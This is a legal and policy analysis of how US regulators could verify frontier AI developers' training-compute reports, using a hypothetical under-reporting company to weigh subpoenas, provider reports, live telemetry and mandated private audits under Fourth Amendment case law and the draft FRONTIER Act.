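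The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft could work in much the same way. A resident inspector at Northfield could immediately ask why the scheduler had sent 15,000 chips to another project. If 15 companies were large enough to need two resident inspectors each, the program would need 30, plus replacements.

The legal basis for resident inspectors is weaker for AI than for nuclear power. Private companies have needed a federal license to run a reactor since Congress opened nuclear power to them in 1954, so plant owners could never expect to operate without inspectors. AI companies have been able to expect this for years. Congress could partly address this difference by requiring companies to accept a resident inspector before starting each new large training run, while exempting existing models.

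A permanent inspector also makes it harder to limit the scope of the search. Daily presence makes inspections regular, but the inspector may overhear research plans, legal advice and private conversations that have nothing to do with compute. The statute would need to list what the inspector could examine, such as scheduler logs, compute budgets and the worksheets behind a compute report. It should also exclude legal advice and employees' personal messages, and specify when the inspector may pass on evidence of other offenses.

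NRC resident inspectors have the practical advantage of working at the reactor site. An evaluator at Northfield's office could read the logs as the scheduler wrote them, but the 40,000 chips would be in the provider's building in Texas. To check that the logs matched the machines, Commerce would have to station someone there as well, get the provider's consent, or ask a judge for a warrant.

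## Does it matter that a cloud provider holds the records, or that data flow continuously?

Northfield has almost no constitutional right to stop its cloud provider from showing its invoices to the government. But a federal statute gives cloud customers some extra protection and could keep a civil agency from getting more detailed usage records. Requiring regular compute reports is probably constitutional if every covered company has to report the same limited facts. A live feed of chip or power readings is the legally riskiest design, because courts disagree about whether the government can constantly track even fishing boats.

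### Bank records and the third-party doctrine

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court applied what lawyers call the third-party doctrine to bank records. Treasury agents suspected a Georgia man, Mitch Miller, of running an illegal whiskey still. They subpoenaed his two banks, which handed over his checks, deposit slips and statements without telling him. The Court ruled that he had no Fourth Amendment claim because the papers were the banks' business records, and a customer who reveals his affairs to a bank takes the risk that the bank will pass them on, even if he expects it to use them only for banking. Three years later, the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

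Under *Miller*, Northfield would have no Fourth Amendment objection if Commerce subpoenaed the invoices from Northfield's provider. Northfield might not even learn of the subpoena. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the Securities and Exchange Commission does not have to tell the target of an investigation when it subpoenas other people's records. Commerce could therefore compare the invoices with the compute report before Northfield knew that anyone doubted it, with much of the surprise of an unannounced inspection but without entering a building.

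The provider still has rights in its own records, as the hotels did in *Patel*, and could go to court to argue that a demand was too broad. But it might not, because the records concern another company's compute report. Northfield could ask for a contract that requires the provider to contest every demand, but a company that rents chips to many customers and wants good relations with Commerce may not agree.

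### *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*

The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had ordered wireless carriers to turn over records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed far more about a person's life than a bank statement does, and that the suspect had not really chosen to share them, because phones generate them automatically and are hard to live without.

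The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended that decision to shorter periods and to data that a person has agreed to let a company collect. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union, police obtained a warrant directing Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the credit union. Google used data from its Location History service, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 meters. Google eventually gave the police three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that he had voluntarily turned the service on and that two hours of data were too little to count as a search.

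Six justices disagreed with the government on June 29. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much information officials obtain, particularly when they can pick any few hours from a database that covers everything. She also wrote that using ordinary phone services does not make people's private information available to the government. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court.

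Kagan's opinion compares cell-tower records with Location History in a way that is useful for sorting a cloud provider's records. Carriers keep cell-tower records for their own business purposes, and most customers don't know the records exist. Location History was more like emails, documents and photographs, which a user regards as his own even though they sit on Google's servers.

Northfield's code, training data and checkpoints are on the provider's machines in this sense. Northfield made them and the provider has no legitimate reason to read them, so Northfield would have a strong claim that a government search of those files is a search of its own papers. The provider's invoices are much closer to Miller's bank records, because the provider writes them to get paid and Northfield knows what they contain.

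Machine telemetry, such as each chip's temperature, power use and activity, is harder to classify. The provider collects it to keep the building running, which makes it similar to the records in *Miller*. But it can reveal a lot about Northfield's research, and Northfield might argue that it never meant to share that. The argument would probably fail, because *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concern where people go, including to doctors, lovers and political meetings, and chip telemetry doesn't reveal that. Renting chips is also easier to avoid than carrying a phone, since a developer can buy its own chips.

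Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but wanted to decide such cases by who owns the information. His approach would divide Northfield's records in much the same way, since the provider owns its invoices and Northfield owns its checkpoints.

In July 2025 Google began storing Location History on users' own devices, and it told the Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. An AI cloud provider could similarly stop keeping detailed usage logs, or let customers encrypt their work so that the provider cannot see it. The provider would still need invoices, but an agency that wants more detailed records should not assume that the provider will keep collecting them.

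### What the Stored Communications Act adds

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, when companies had begun sending their data to outside computers for processing. The act restricts what a provider of storage or processing services to the public may give the government. A company that rents AI chips to the public fits that description well. A developer that trains on its own chips does not, so the act does not protect the internal training records of a company like Google. There are arguments on both sides about whether the act covers a data center built for a single customer.

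The protection depends on the kind of record:

| What the provider holds | Example | How a civil agency could get it from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Basic account records | Customer's name, length and type of service, session times, means of payment | Administrative subpoena |
| Other records about the customer | Hourly activity of the chips Northfield rented | Northfield's consent; the act's court orders are for criminal investigations |
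| Customer files | Code, training data, checkpoints | On paper, a subpoena with notice to Northfield; in practice, providers expect a warrant |
| Records about the provider's own business | Total chips in the building, power bills, maintenance logs | Ordinary subpoena |

The second row creates a problem for a compute regulator. The act lets criminal investigators get detailed usage records with a court order if they can point to specific facts showing that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. It provides no equivalent order for a civil agency checking a report. Commerce could have an excellent reason to see the hourly activity of Northfield's chips and still be unable to get it from the provider.

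Even a demand for invoices could be disputed. The act's list of account records covers the type of service and session times and lengths, but does not mention how much a customer bought. A court would probably treat the rental of 40,000 chips for 90 days as a description of the service, but a cautious provider might refuse to reveal the quantity without a ruling, because it can be sued for disclosing too much.

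The act covers checkpoints more clearly. Its rules on customer files extend to material that a provider's computers create by processing what the customer sent, which fairly describes training a model. Under the act, an agency can subpoena these files if the customer gets notice. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of emails, even if the act allows less. Since then, providers have generally insisted on a warrant before handing over contents, and a civil agency usually can't get a criminal warrant. Kagan's remark about documents on Google's servers will make providers more insistent.

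Commerce has a simple way around much of this. The act restricts the provider and not the customer, so Commerce can subpoena Northfield for its own files and its own copies of the usage records. The drawback is that Northfield then knows about the investigation and could delete things. The act helps here too. A provider must preserve the records it holds for 90 days when a government agency asks, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. The agency needs no judge to make the request. Commerce could therefore ask the provider to freeze its records on Monday and serve Northfield with a subpoena on Tuesday. (Some scholars argue that copying a customer's private files in this way is itself a seizure, so Commerce would do better to limit the request to usage records.)

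A better solution is for Congress to add a sentence to the compute law allowing providers to give the agency specified usage records despite the Stored Communications Act. Neither an agency regulation nor a state law could create that exception. Customers could also consent to disclosure in their rental contracts, and Congress could require large developers to do so.

### Is a regular report a search?

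Unlike a subpoena, which is issued to answer a particular question about a particular company, a reporting duty requires information from everyone on a schedule, without any suspicion. Courts have mostly accepted such duties, as long as the reports are short.

The Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000, with the customer's name, address, occupation and social security number. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that this duty did not violate the banks' Fourth Amendment rights, because the information was limited and had a sensible connection to a problem Congress wanted to solve. The Court also upheld a duty to keep records of customers' accounts, reasoning that keeping a record does not by itself disclose it to the government, since officials would still need a subpoena or other legal process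 to see it.

Justice Lewis Powell was one of the six justices who voted for the result, but he wrote separately that a much broader reporting duty would raise serious constitutional questions. He thought that financial records at some point reveal so much about a person's activities and beliefs that the government cannot collect them in bulk.

In January 2019, federal judge Paul Engelmayer blocked a New York City law a month before it was due to take effect. The law required Airbnb and similar websites to file a monthly report on every short-term rental in the city, so that the city could find apartments that owners were illegally renting to tourists. Each report would have included the host's name and contact details, the address, the number of days rented and the money earned. Engelmayer ruled that the websites had their own Fourth Amendment interest in their customer records, and that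 the city could not take all those records every month regardless of whether a particular host had done anything wrong. The law also gave the websites no way to contest a demand before they had to comply. He pointed out that the city could still subpoena records about hosts it suspected.

The ruling was preliminary, and the city settled in 2020 and adopted a narrower law before any appeals court decided the case. Part of the ruling's reasoning has also weakened. According to a brief by the Liberty Justice Center (2026), a law firm that litigates against government overreach, the Second Circuit ruled in 2025 that New York could penalize landlords for withholding rental information. The brief says the court's reason was that landlords could challenge the demand under the state's ordinary court procedures, and adds that the Fifth Circuit accepted a Texas records law for a similar reason. If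 a general right to sue is enough, few reporting laws will fail for lack of precompliance review, though a judge could still object to the quantity of data.

The newest appellate decision concerns the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. The act requires companies to give the Treasury the name, date of birth, address and an identity document of each person who owns or controls them, and to report any change within 30 days. A small-business association and a property manager argued that the act allowed searches without suspicion for general law enforcement.

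On December 16, 2025, a panel of the Eleventh Circuit unanimously rejected that argument in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. Judge Brasher (2025) reasoned that the duty applied equally to every company within the definition, so officials had no discretion to abuse. The information was no more detailed than in *Shultz*. The act also limits which agencies can see the data, requires the Treasury to protect it, and requires regular audits of how officials use it. Brasher noted that reporting duties are common in federal law, such as those for lobbyists and political committees.

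The decision addressed only a facial challenge, so a company with unusually sensitive information could still bring its own case. The law now does much less than Congress intended, because the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. The government told the Supreme Court that a rule removing the duty from Americans might leave nothing to decide, according to MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*. West Virginia and 24 other states nonetheless filed a brief in the case, according to the docket for the Supreme Court's *National Small Business United v. Scott Bessent* (2026). On the first day of its term in October, the Court declined to hear the case, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026). The Eleventh Circuit's ruling therefore stands, but it binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

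A compute report like Northfield's would be easy to defend under these cases. It gives a total, a chip count, a peak speed, a utilization figure, dates and a location. None of this is about private individuals, and every developer above a threshold would file the same form. The legal risk would increase if Commerce asked developers to attach the scheduler log every month, because a log listing every experiment by every engineer would be more like the Airbnb data, though still much less personal.

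### Reports from the provider

The rule in *Shultz* is most useful here because it makes the bank report its customer's large cash deposits, so the government does not have to rely on the depositor. Congress could copy this by requiring cloud providers to report each month on any customer that used more than, say, 2 million chip-hours (roughly 2,800 chips running constantly). The form would contain the customer's name, the type of chip and the total hours.

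A partial precedent is Commerce's January 2024 proposal that American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, so it would not have applied to Northfield.

A reporting threshold gives customers a reason to stay below it. Northfield used 28.8 million chip-hours in each 30-day month, so it would have to divide its work among at least 15 providers to avoid being reported. Banks faced the same problem when customers began making many deposits of just under $10,000. Congress responded in 1986 by making it a crime to break up transactions to avoid a report. A compute law would need a similar rule, and should make providers count affiliated companies as a single customer.

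### Trackers on fishing boats

No court has ruled on live monitoring of AI chips. The closest cases concern satellite trackers that regulators required on fishing boats, and the two leading decisions reached different results.

In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023), charter boat owners in the Gulf of Mexico challenged a rule that required them to install trackers and transmit their position at least hourly, even when they carried no customers. The Fifth Circuit struck down the rule, holding that the fisheries statute did not authorize the trackers and that Commerce had neither properly answered the public's privacy objections nor shown that the benefits justified the cost. The judges added that the rule very likely violated the Fourth Amendment, because they did not think charter fishing was closely regulated, but they did not need to rest the decision on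 that point.

Maine's rule is stricter. Lobstermen with federal permits must carry a tracker that reports at least once a minute whenever the boat is in the water. According to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Maine lobsterman asks Supreme Court to hear legal challenge*, the tracker must stay on even when the boat is moored or the owner is using it for pleasure. The foundation represents Frank Thompson, a lobsterman who sued the state. According to ELR's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), a federal district judge dismissed the case but encouraged an appeal to get a definitive answer from a higher court. The First Circuit upheld the dismissal on November 18, 2025, treating the tracking as an administrative search and applying the looser rules for closely regulated industries.

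Thompson asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Maine at first chose not to respond, but the justices asked it to in June 2026, according to the docket for *Frank Thompson v. Carl Wilson* (2026). That usually means at least one of them is interested. But the Court turned the case down on October 5, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026), leaving about 1,200 Maine lobstermen subject to the rule.

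The refusal sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices agreed with the First Circuit. It is still a little surprising, because *Chatrie* had come out three months earlier and the Court could have told the First Circuit to reconsider the trackers in light of it. The Liberty Justice Center had pointed out, in a brief it later withdrew, that police need a warrant to follow a suspected criminal's movements while Maine can follow an honest lobsterman's indefinitely. The First Circuit's answer was that cases about criminal investigations are not directly comparable with regulatory ones. That distinction is fair when regulators need the data to manage a fishery, but less convincing if they can freely pass the data to prosecutors.

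The two decisions can be reconciled, because commercial lobster fishing has a long history of detailed regulation and the Fifth Circuit considered charter boats separately. Only the court that found a closely regulated industry upheld live tracking. Frontier AI probably isn't such an industry under current law, so live monitoring of AI chips would be harder to defend.

### Would a feed from a data center be any different?

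Commerce could point out that a data center stays in one place and that a power sensor there records what a machine is doing, whereas a boat tracker records where its owner spends his free time. This substantial difference greatly weakens objections based on *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

The closest decision on electricity is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), in which residents of Naperville, Illinois, objected to meters that recorded their power use every 15 minutes. The Seventh Circuit ruled that collecting the readings was a search, because they could reveal what people were doing at home. But the court found the search reasonable, since the city's utility collected the readings to run its grid and not to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the readings were more frequent or if other officials could see them easily.

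A feed to detect AI training would be more intrusive in both respects. A training run's power use rises and falls about once a second, so a reading every 15 minutes would miss the pattern. Commerce would need 900 readings in the time Naperville took one, and it would be collecting them to enforce the law. But the Fourth Amendment protects homes most strongly, and a data center is not a home, so a court could reasonably rule either way.

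Who installs the sensor may matter as well. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police carried out a search when they attached a tracker to a suspect's car. The Court did not need to decide how much privacy he had on public roads. If Commerce officials clamped sensors onto the provider's power cables without permission, the provider could rely on *Jones*. Requiring the provider to install the sensors would avoid the physical trespass but might still be a search. The Maine lobstermen have to install their own trackers, and the First Circuit still analyzed that rule as a search.

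A company can object to a subpoena before handing over records, but a continuous feed offers no natural point to object because it sends data every second. Congress could require Commerce to issue an order for each site, stating what the sensors will measure and for how long, and to give the provider perhaps 60 days to challenge it before the sensors are switched on. Adding a measurement would require a new order.

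*Mexican Gulf* also shows the risk of relying on old statutes. Commerce lost largely because its fisheries law did not clearly authorize it to require trackers, and the Defense Production Act's power to require "reports" would be an equally doubtful basis for a live feed. Congress should explicitly authorize a live feed if it wants one.

### Hans's criticism of bulk data demands

The rules on administrative searches grew out of visits to apartments and warehouses, where an inspector could examine only a limited amount in one visit. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, argues that these rules work badly when a regulator demands a company's entire database. One such demand can cover millions of people, and the agency can keep the data for years and use them for other purposes. Under the third-party doctrine, only the company can object, even though the data are about its customers.

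Hans's main example is the taxi records that New York City released in 2014 after a public records request. The city had tried to disguise the cab and driver numbers, but a computer scientist quickly reversed the disguise. A graduate student then matched trips with photographs of celebrities getting into cabs. The regulator had collected the data for an ordinary purpose, and the harm came later because it was careless in releasing them.

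He would return to the stricter conditions of the early inspection cases and add a requirement that the agency collect no more than it needs. Because courts may be slow to act, he also recommends that agencies adopt the Fair Information Practice Principles, a long-standing set of privacy standards that includes limits on what an organization can use data for.

Brasher's opinion in the ownership case contains a good reply, although he was not responding to Hans. A law that requires the same few facts from everyone gives officials less opportunity to single someone out than individual investigations do. Congress can address leaks and misuse in the same law, as it did when it restricted access to the ownership data and ordered audits. A regulator might add that it often cannot form a suspicion about anyone until it has some data from everyone. Commerce, for example, would not have doubted Northfield's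 report without seeing the invoices.

The reply is convincing for short reports but much less so for continuous data feeds. Safeguards on a database of company owners protect a few lines about each person. A database of second-by-second readings from every large AI cluster would show when each developer started a big run, how long it lasted and when it failed. Competitors and foreign governments would have strong reasons to steal it, and an official with a grudge against a company could search it for that company's records. Hans is mainly concerned with consumers, who would barely appear in such data, but his remedy of collecting less data would work well here too.

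### Report, query or feed for Northfield

Suppose the compute law requires Northfield to declare its 25,000-chip run in advance, and the run begins on the first day of a month. If all 40,000 rented chips are in fact training the model at 40% utilization, the total will pass 10^26 operations on day 73. An agency that wants to intervene before then needs to notice the 15,000 undeclared chips fairly quickly. In the table, a query is a narrow subpoena for records that the provider or Northfield keeps for the purpose.

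| Design | What Commerce receives | Earliest sign of trouble | What it would miss | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield's own quarterly report | Northfield's figures | None, if the report is false | Any lie that is consistent with itself | Very low |
| Provider's monthly report | Total chip-hours for each large customer | About day 37 | What the chips were doing; chips that Northfield owns | Low, with an exception to the Stored Communications Act |
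| Query | Job records for the extra 15,000 chips | About day 58, if nobody objects | Falsely labeled jobs | Low |
| Live feed | Power or activity readings every second | Within days | Well-disguised training; clusters without sensors | High |

The dates in the middle two rows assume that the provider files within a week after each month ends and has 21 days to answer a query. The first monthly report would show 28.8 million chip-hours, although the declared run needed only 18 million. Commerce could send a query the same day and have the job records two weeks before the model crossed the threshold. But a court fight over the query would easily use up those two weeks, and Commerce would then learn the truth only after training had ended.

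For Northfield, the provider's monthly report followed by a query is the best choice. Northfield's own report is even safer legally, but Commerce would detect nothing from it alone. The monthly report gives Commerce about a month less warning than a continuous feed would, and no direct evidence of what the chips were doing. That is tolerable when the law only requires a developer to file a safety plan. It would be more serious if the law prohibited runs above 10^26 operations, because the prohibited model might already exist by the time Commerce had the records.

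Congress could reduce the loss by requiring providers to record the second-by-second readings and keep them on site for a year. *Shultz* supports a duty to keep records that the government cannot see without further legal process, though nobody has tested that reasoning on sensors. Commerce could then request a particular week's readings from particular machines once the monthly totals gave it a reason to. It could find out whether Northfield's extra 15,000 chips had been training, but only afterward. Live feeds would be easiest to defend as a penalty for companies after a court had found that they filed a false report.

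## Can the law make private auditors do the checking?

Congress can require AI developers to hire private auditors, and the Constitution probably gives it wide latitude to do so. But neither the audits Illinois mandates nor those in the FRONTIER Act clearly require anyone to check a compute figure. The developer would also choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement that worked very badly when researchers tested it on polluting factories in India.

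### Two tiers of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. Counting integer operations prevents a developer from leaving out some of the work by moving it to an integer format. The definition does not settle whether to count repeated calculations or the compute a model uses to generate its own training data.

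Whether a frontier developer needs an audit depends on its size over the previous three years, including its affiliates.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
| Who checks | An outside auditor, who needs no license | An IVO licensed by Commerce, in addition to the outside auditor |
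| What they ask | Did the company follow its own published safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's other precautions good enough? |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The company | The company and Commerce at the same time |

Suppose Northfield has earned $400 million and spent $3 billion on AI over the past three years. If it admitted to having a frontier model, it would be a large developer and need a yearly audit but not an IVO. The sponsors' discussion draft in June was stricter, requiring every large developer to hire a licensed IVO for a check every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

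Both the yearly auditor and the IVO are entitled to timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, but the developer can impose security rules. It can require the yearly auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid the auditor to copy them, keep them or take notes. Its rules for an IVO must be narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential information, and the IVO must describe any serious limit on its access in its report.

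Someone reading a safety policy might tolerate a ban on notes, but an auditor could hardly reconcile a log of many thousands of jobs with a stack of invoices without taking any. The auditor would have to do the arithmetic on Northfield's computers with Northfield's software.

The Under Secretary of Commerce can order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example to reproduce an IVO's findings or after a serious safety incident. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can also ask for the IVO's unredacted report and its supporting material. Both the IVO and the developer must keep the report and that material for at least five years.

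The yearly audit gives the government less, and the bill is inconsistent about how much. One clause gives both officials access to a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Neither clause covers the auditor's working papers.

None of this would happen quickly. If Congress passed the July text in January 2027, large developers would have until January 2028 to hire their first auditors. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for IVOs, and very large developers would have a year after the first suitable license to comply. Even if Commerce licensed an IVO on the last of those days, the first IVO report might not arrive until early 2029.

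Rep. Trahan's revised version lets states go further than federal law. This matters for audits because the July text would have barred states from imposing their own third-party audits on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois act among that text's targets. Hashim and colleagues report that Rep. Obernolte, who led the July bill, has not formally joined the revision.

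### Illinois and the White House deadline

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, but the state does not license the auditors. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence", but the act does not expressly let any agency write rules defining those phrases. Accountants have had decades to agree on how to audit a balance sheet, but there is no comparable standard for counting the operations in a training run. Two competent auditors could therefore use different methods on Northfield's logs and both say they had complied.

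The White House has also set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for six companies to hire external safety auditors. The deadline comes from a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, not from a statute or executive order. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined the accord after meeting President Trump in September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

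The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the end of December, each company is also supposed to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. There is no deadline for the auditors to start or finish their work.

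A company that missed the deadline would therefore break a promise but not a law. The FTC might have a case if a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models, since that could be a deceptive business practice. It would have a much weaker case against a company that only missed the deadline.

Some of the accord's critics sell audits themselves. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' technology and offers AI audits, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues for rules that would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors would gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors, but they are probably right about the danger. A company that only has to hire an auditor by a deadline has little reason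 to choose the most rigorous one.

### Why these audits might never reach the count

The FRONTIER Act's audits could miss Northfield's error even if the company could not use its own figure to stay outside the law. Suppose it has an older model that took 2 × 10^26 operations. Northfield is then a large developer and is audited every year, but the auditor checks whether Northfield followed its safety framework for each of its frontier models, and its newest model isn't listed as one.

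A careful auditor would ask how Northfield drew up the list, but the bill does not require this. An auditor who did not ask could still sign an honest report.

The other filings in the July text would not expose the error either. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, but the report does not have to cover compute, so the bill's ban on knowingly false statements in it does not cover compute. Large developers also file a statement with Commerce, which gives names, addresses and owners.

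Commerce could fix part of this by regulation. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and could require each framework to include a procedure for counting operations and deciding which models are covered. The yearly auditor would then have to test that procedure. The July text also requires a large developer to comply with its framework, so a company that ignored its own counting procedure would be breaking the law. Northfield might object that frameworks are for managing catastrophic risk, and that counting operations does not do that. Commerce could reasonably reply that a developer cannot apply its safety procedures to a frontier model it has failed to recognize as one.

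Regulation would not help with a developer that denies being covered. To reach such a developer, Congress would need to base the audit duty on something the developer doesn't calculate for itself, such as the number of chip-hours it buys in a year.

The bill also doesn't require the right evidence to be kept. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) criticizes it for not requiring records made at the time of the events, and argues that oversight begins too late without them. An IVO must keep the material that supports its report, but no one has to keep scheduler logs before an IVO is hired.

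### What a compute audit of Northfield would test

A compute audit would start by comparing Northfield's declared run of 25,000 chips for 90 days with the invoices for 40,000 chips. The difference over 90 days is 32.4 million chip-hours. The auditor could then run six tests.

| Test | What the auditor does | What would count against Northfield |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rules | Reads the worksheet behind the figure and compares it with the legal definition | It leaves out reinforcement learning or integer operations |
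| All the chips | Gets invoices directly from the provider, then searches Northfield's payments for other providers and affiliates | Rented chips that appear nowhere in the worksheet |
| Operations | Recalculates the total from the model's design, the batch size and the number of training steps | A total well above 7.8 × 10^25 |
| Other work | Examines a random sample of the jobs said to account for the extra chip-hours | Training under another name |
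| History | Traces the released model back through its checkpoints | A gap, or a stage of training that Northfield did not declare |
| People | Interviews engineers and finance staff separately | Accounts that differ from the records or from each other |

Financial auditors ask a client's bank to confirm the balance directly to them, so that the client cannot alter the reply. A compute auditor should likewise ask the cloud provider to confirm the developer's usage. The audit's biggest legal advantage over a subpoena is that Northfield's consent would lift the Stored Communications Act's limits on hourly usage records, and a law could require Northfield to consent. The FRONTIER Act requires only the developer to give access, so the provider could still refuse to help. Northfield would need a clause in its rental contract requiring the provider to answer.

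The auditor would need only a small sample. For Northfield's model to have crossed the threshold at 40% utilization, about 15.4 million of the extra chip-hours, or 48%, would have to be disguised training. The auditor could pick chip-hours at random and examine the job each came from, much as financial auditors sample by the dollar so that larger transactions are more likely to be picked. Ten draws would include at least one disguised job more than 99% of the time. Thirty draws would include one 96% of the time even if only a tenth of the hours were disguised training.

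Picking a mislabeled job to check helps only if the auditor recognizes that the label is false. A training job labeled "customer service" would look ordinary in the log, so the auditor would have to read its code, find out which files it changed and perhaps run part of it again. That requires an engineer with experience of large training runs, and most of those engineers work for AI developers.

The auditor should report a range with reasons rather than a yes or no. If the logs supported a utilization of between 38% and 42% and the auditor found no problems with the other jobs, the auditor could report that the model took between 7.4 × 10^25 and 8.2 × 10^25 operations. If the logs were missing, the auditor should decline to confirm the figure. A law would need to attach some consequence to that refusal, because otherwise a developer with something to hide would prefer it to any other result.

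### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have environmental audits since a court ordered the scheme in 1996. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, but each plant chose its own and paid it directly.

In 2009 and 2010, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

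The new system made several changes at once. The researchers assigned the auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Teams from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust from their chimneys). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many were writing down whatever number would pass.

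Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same auditors often worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully on plants in the new system. This is strong evidence that the old system, rather than the quality of the auditors, caused most of the false reports.

By the end of the experiment, plants in the new system had also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors statewide.

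The experiment cannot show which change had the largest effect, because every plant in the new system got the random assignment, the central payment and the repeat checks together. An AI developer's auditor would also charge much more than a Gujarati dye factory's and would have a more valuable reputation to lose. But if only about 15 companies need compute audits, an auditor that offends one of them loses a large part of its market.

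The July text addresses only some of this. It bars financial ties between a developer and its yearly auditor, as well as payment that depends on the result. But a developer can still decline to rehire an auditor who found something, and both know this during the audit. Licensing IVOs helps keep out incompetent firms, but it would not be enough by itself, since Gujarat's auditors were certified too.

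The Under Secretary's power to order a second assessment is the bill's closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements, but it applies only to very large developers. Congress could add the rest fairly simply. Developers would pay a fixed fee into a fund run by Commerce, which would draw each company's auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms without conflicts. A second team would recount one audit in five, or three a year if there were 15 companies.

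### When a private audit is a government search

A developer can object to an audit under the Fourth Amendment only if the auditor counts as acting for the government. The leading case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned drug and alcohol tests on railroad workers.

Federal rules required railroads, most of them private companies, to take blood and urine samples from crew members after serious accidents. Other rules allowed, but did not require, railroads to test workers after smaller incidents and certain safety violations. Railroad unions challenged both sets of rules. The Supreme Court readily treated the compulsory tests as government action, because a railroad that tests its workers on the government's orders acts as the government's instrument.

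The Court reached the same conclusion about the optional tests because the government had done more than passively let private companies decide whether to test. The rules overrode state laws and union contracts that obstructed testing, gave the government a right to the results, and forbade railroads to bargain away the power to test. Workers who refused a test had to leave the job for a time.

This reasoning would probably make an audit under the FRONTIER Act a search, because Northfield must hire the auditor and open its records or risk daily penalties. An IVO is even closer to the government, because it holds a federal license and reports directly to Commerce, and the Under Secretary can order it to look again.

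The Tenth Circuit's 2016 decision in *United States v. Ackerman* supports this view. A private nonprofit that helps fight child abuse had opened a man's email after his provider flagged one of the attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, wrote that the nonprofit was a government entity, or at least the government's agent, largely because federal statutes gave it duties and powers that no ordinary private group had.

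Unlike the railroad workers, who had no say in who tested them, Northfield picks its auditor, signs a contract and sets the security rules. Federal law has also allowed regulators to demand independently audited accounts from public companies since the 1930s, and courts have not treated each of those audits as a government search. A judge could use this history to hold that the Fourth Amendment does not apply. Assigning auditors at random would make audits more honest, but it would weaken that argument by making them look more like government searches.

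It would probably survive anyway. In *Skinner*, the Court upheld the tests 7–2 without requiring a warrant or any suspicion of the individual worker. The rules narrowly defined when a test took place and what it involved, so a warrant would have added little, and the evidence would have disappeared from the blood while someone applied for one. A yearly audit that covers every large developer and checks only the operation count would be similarly predictable. Scheduler logs can disappear too, but requiring developers to keep them is a better solution than rushing the audit. The law should still provide precompliance review for disputed records.

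Audits under the White House accord raise much less difficulty, because a company that invites an auditor in has consented.

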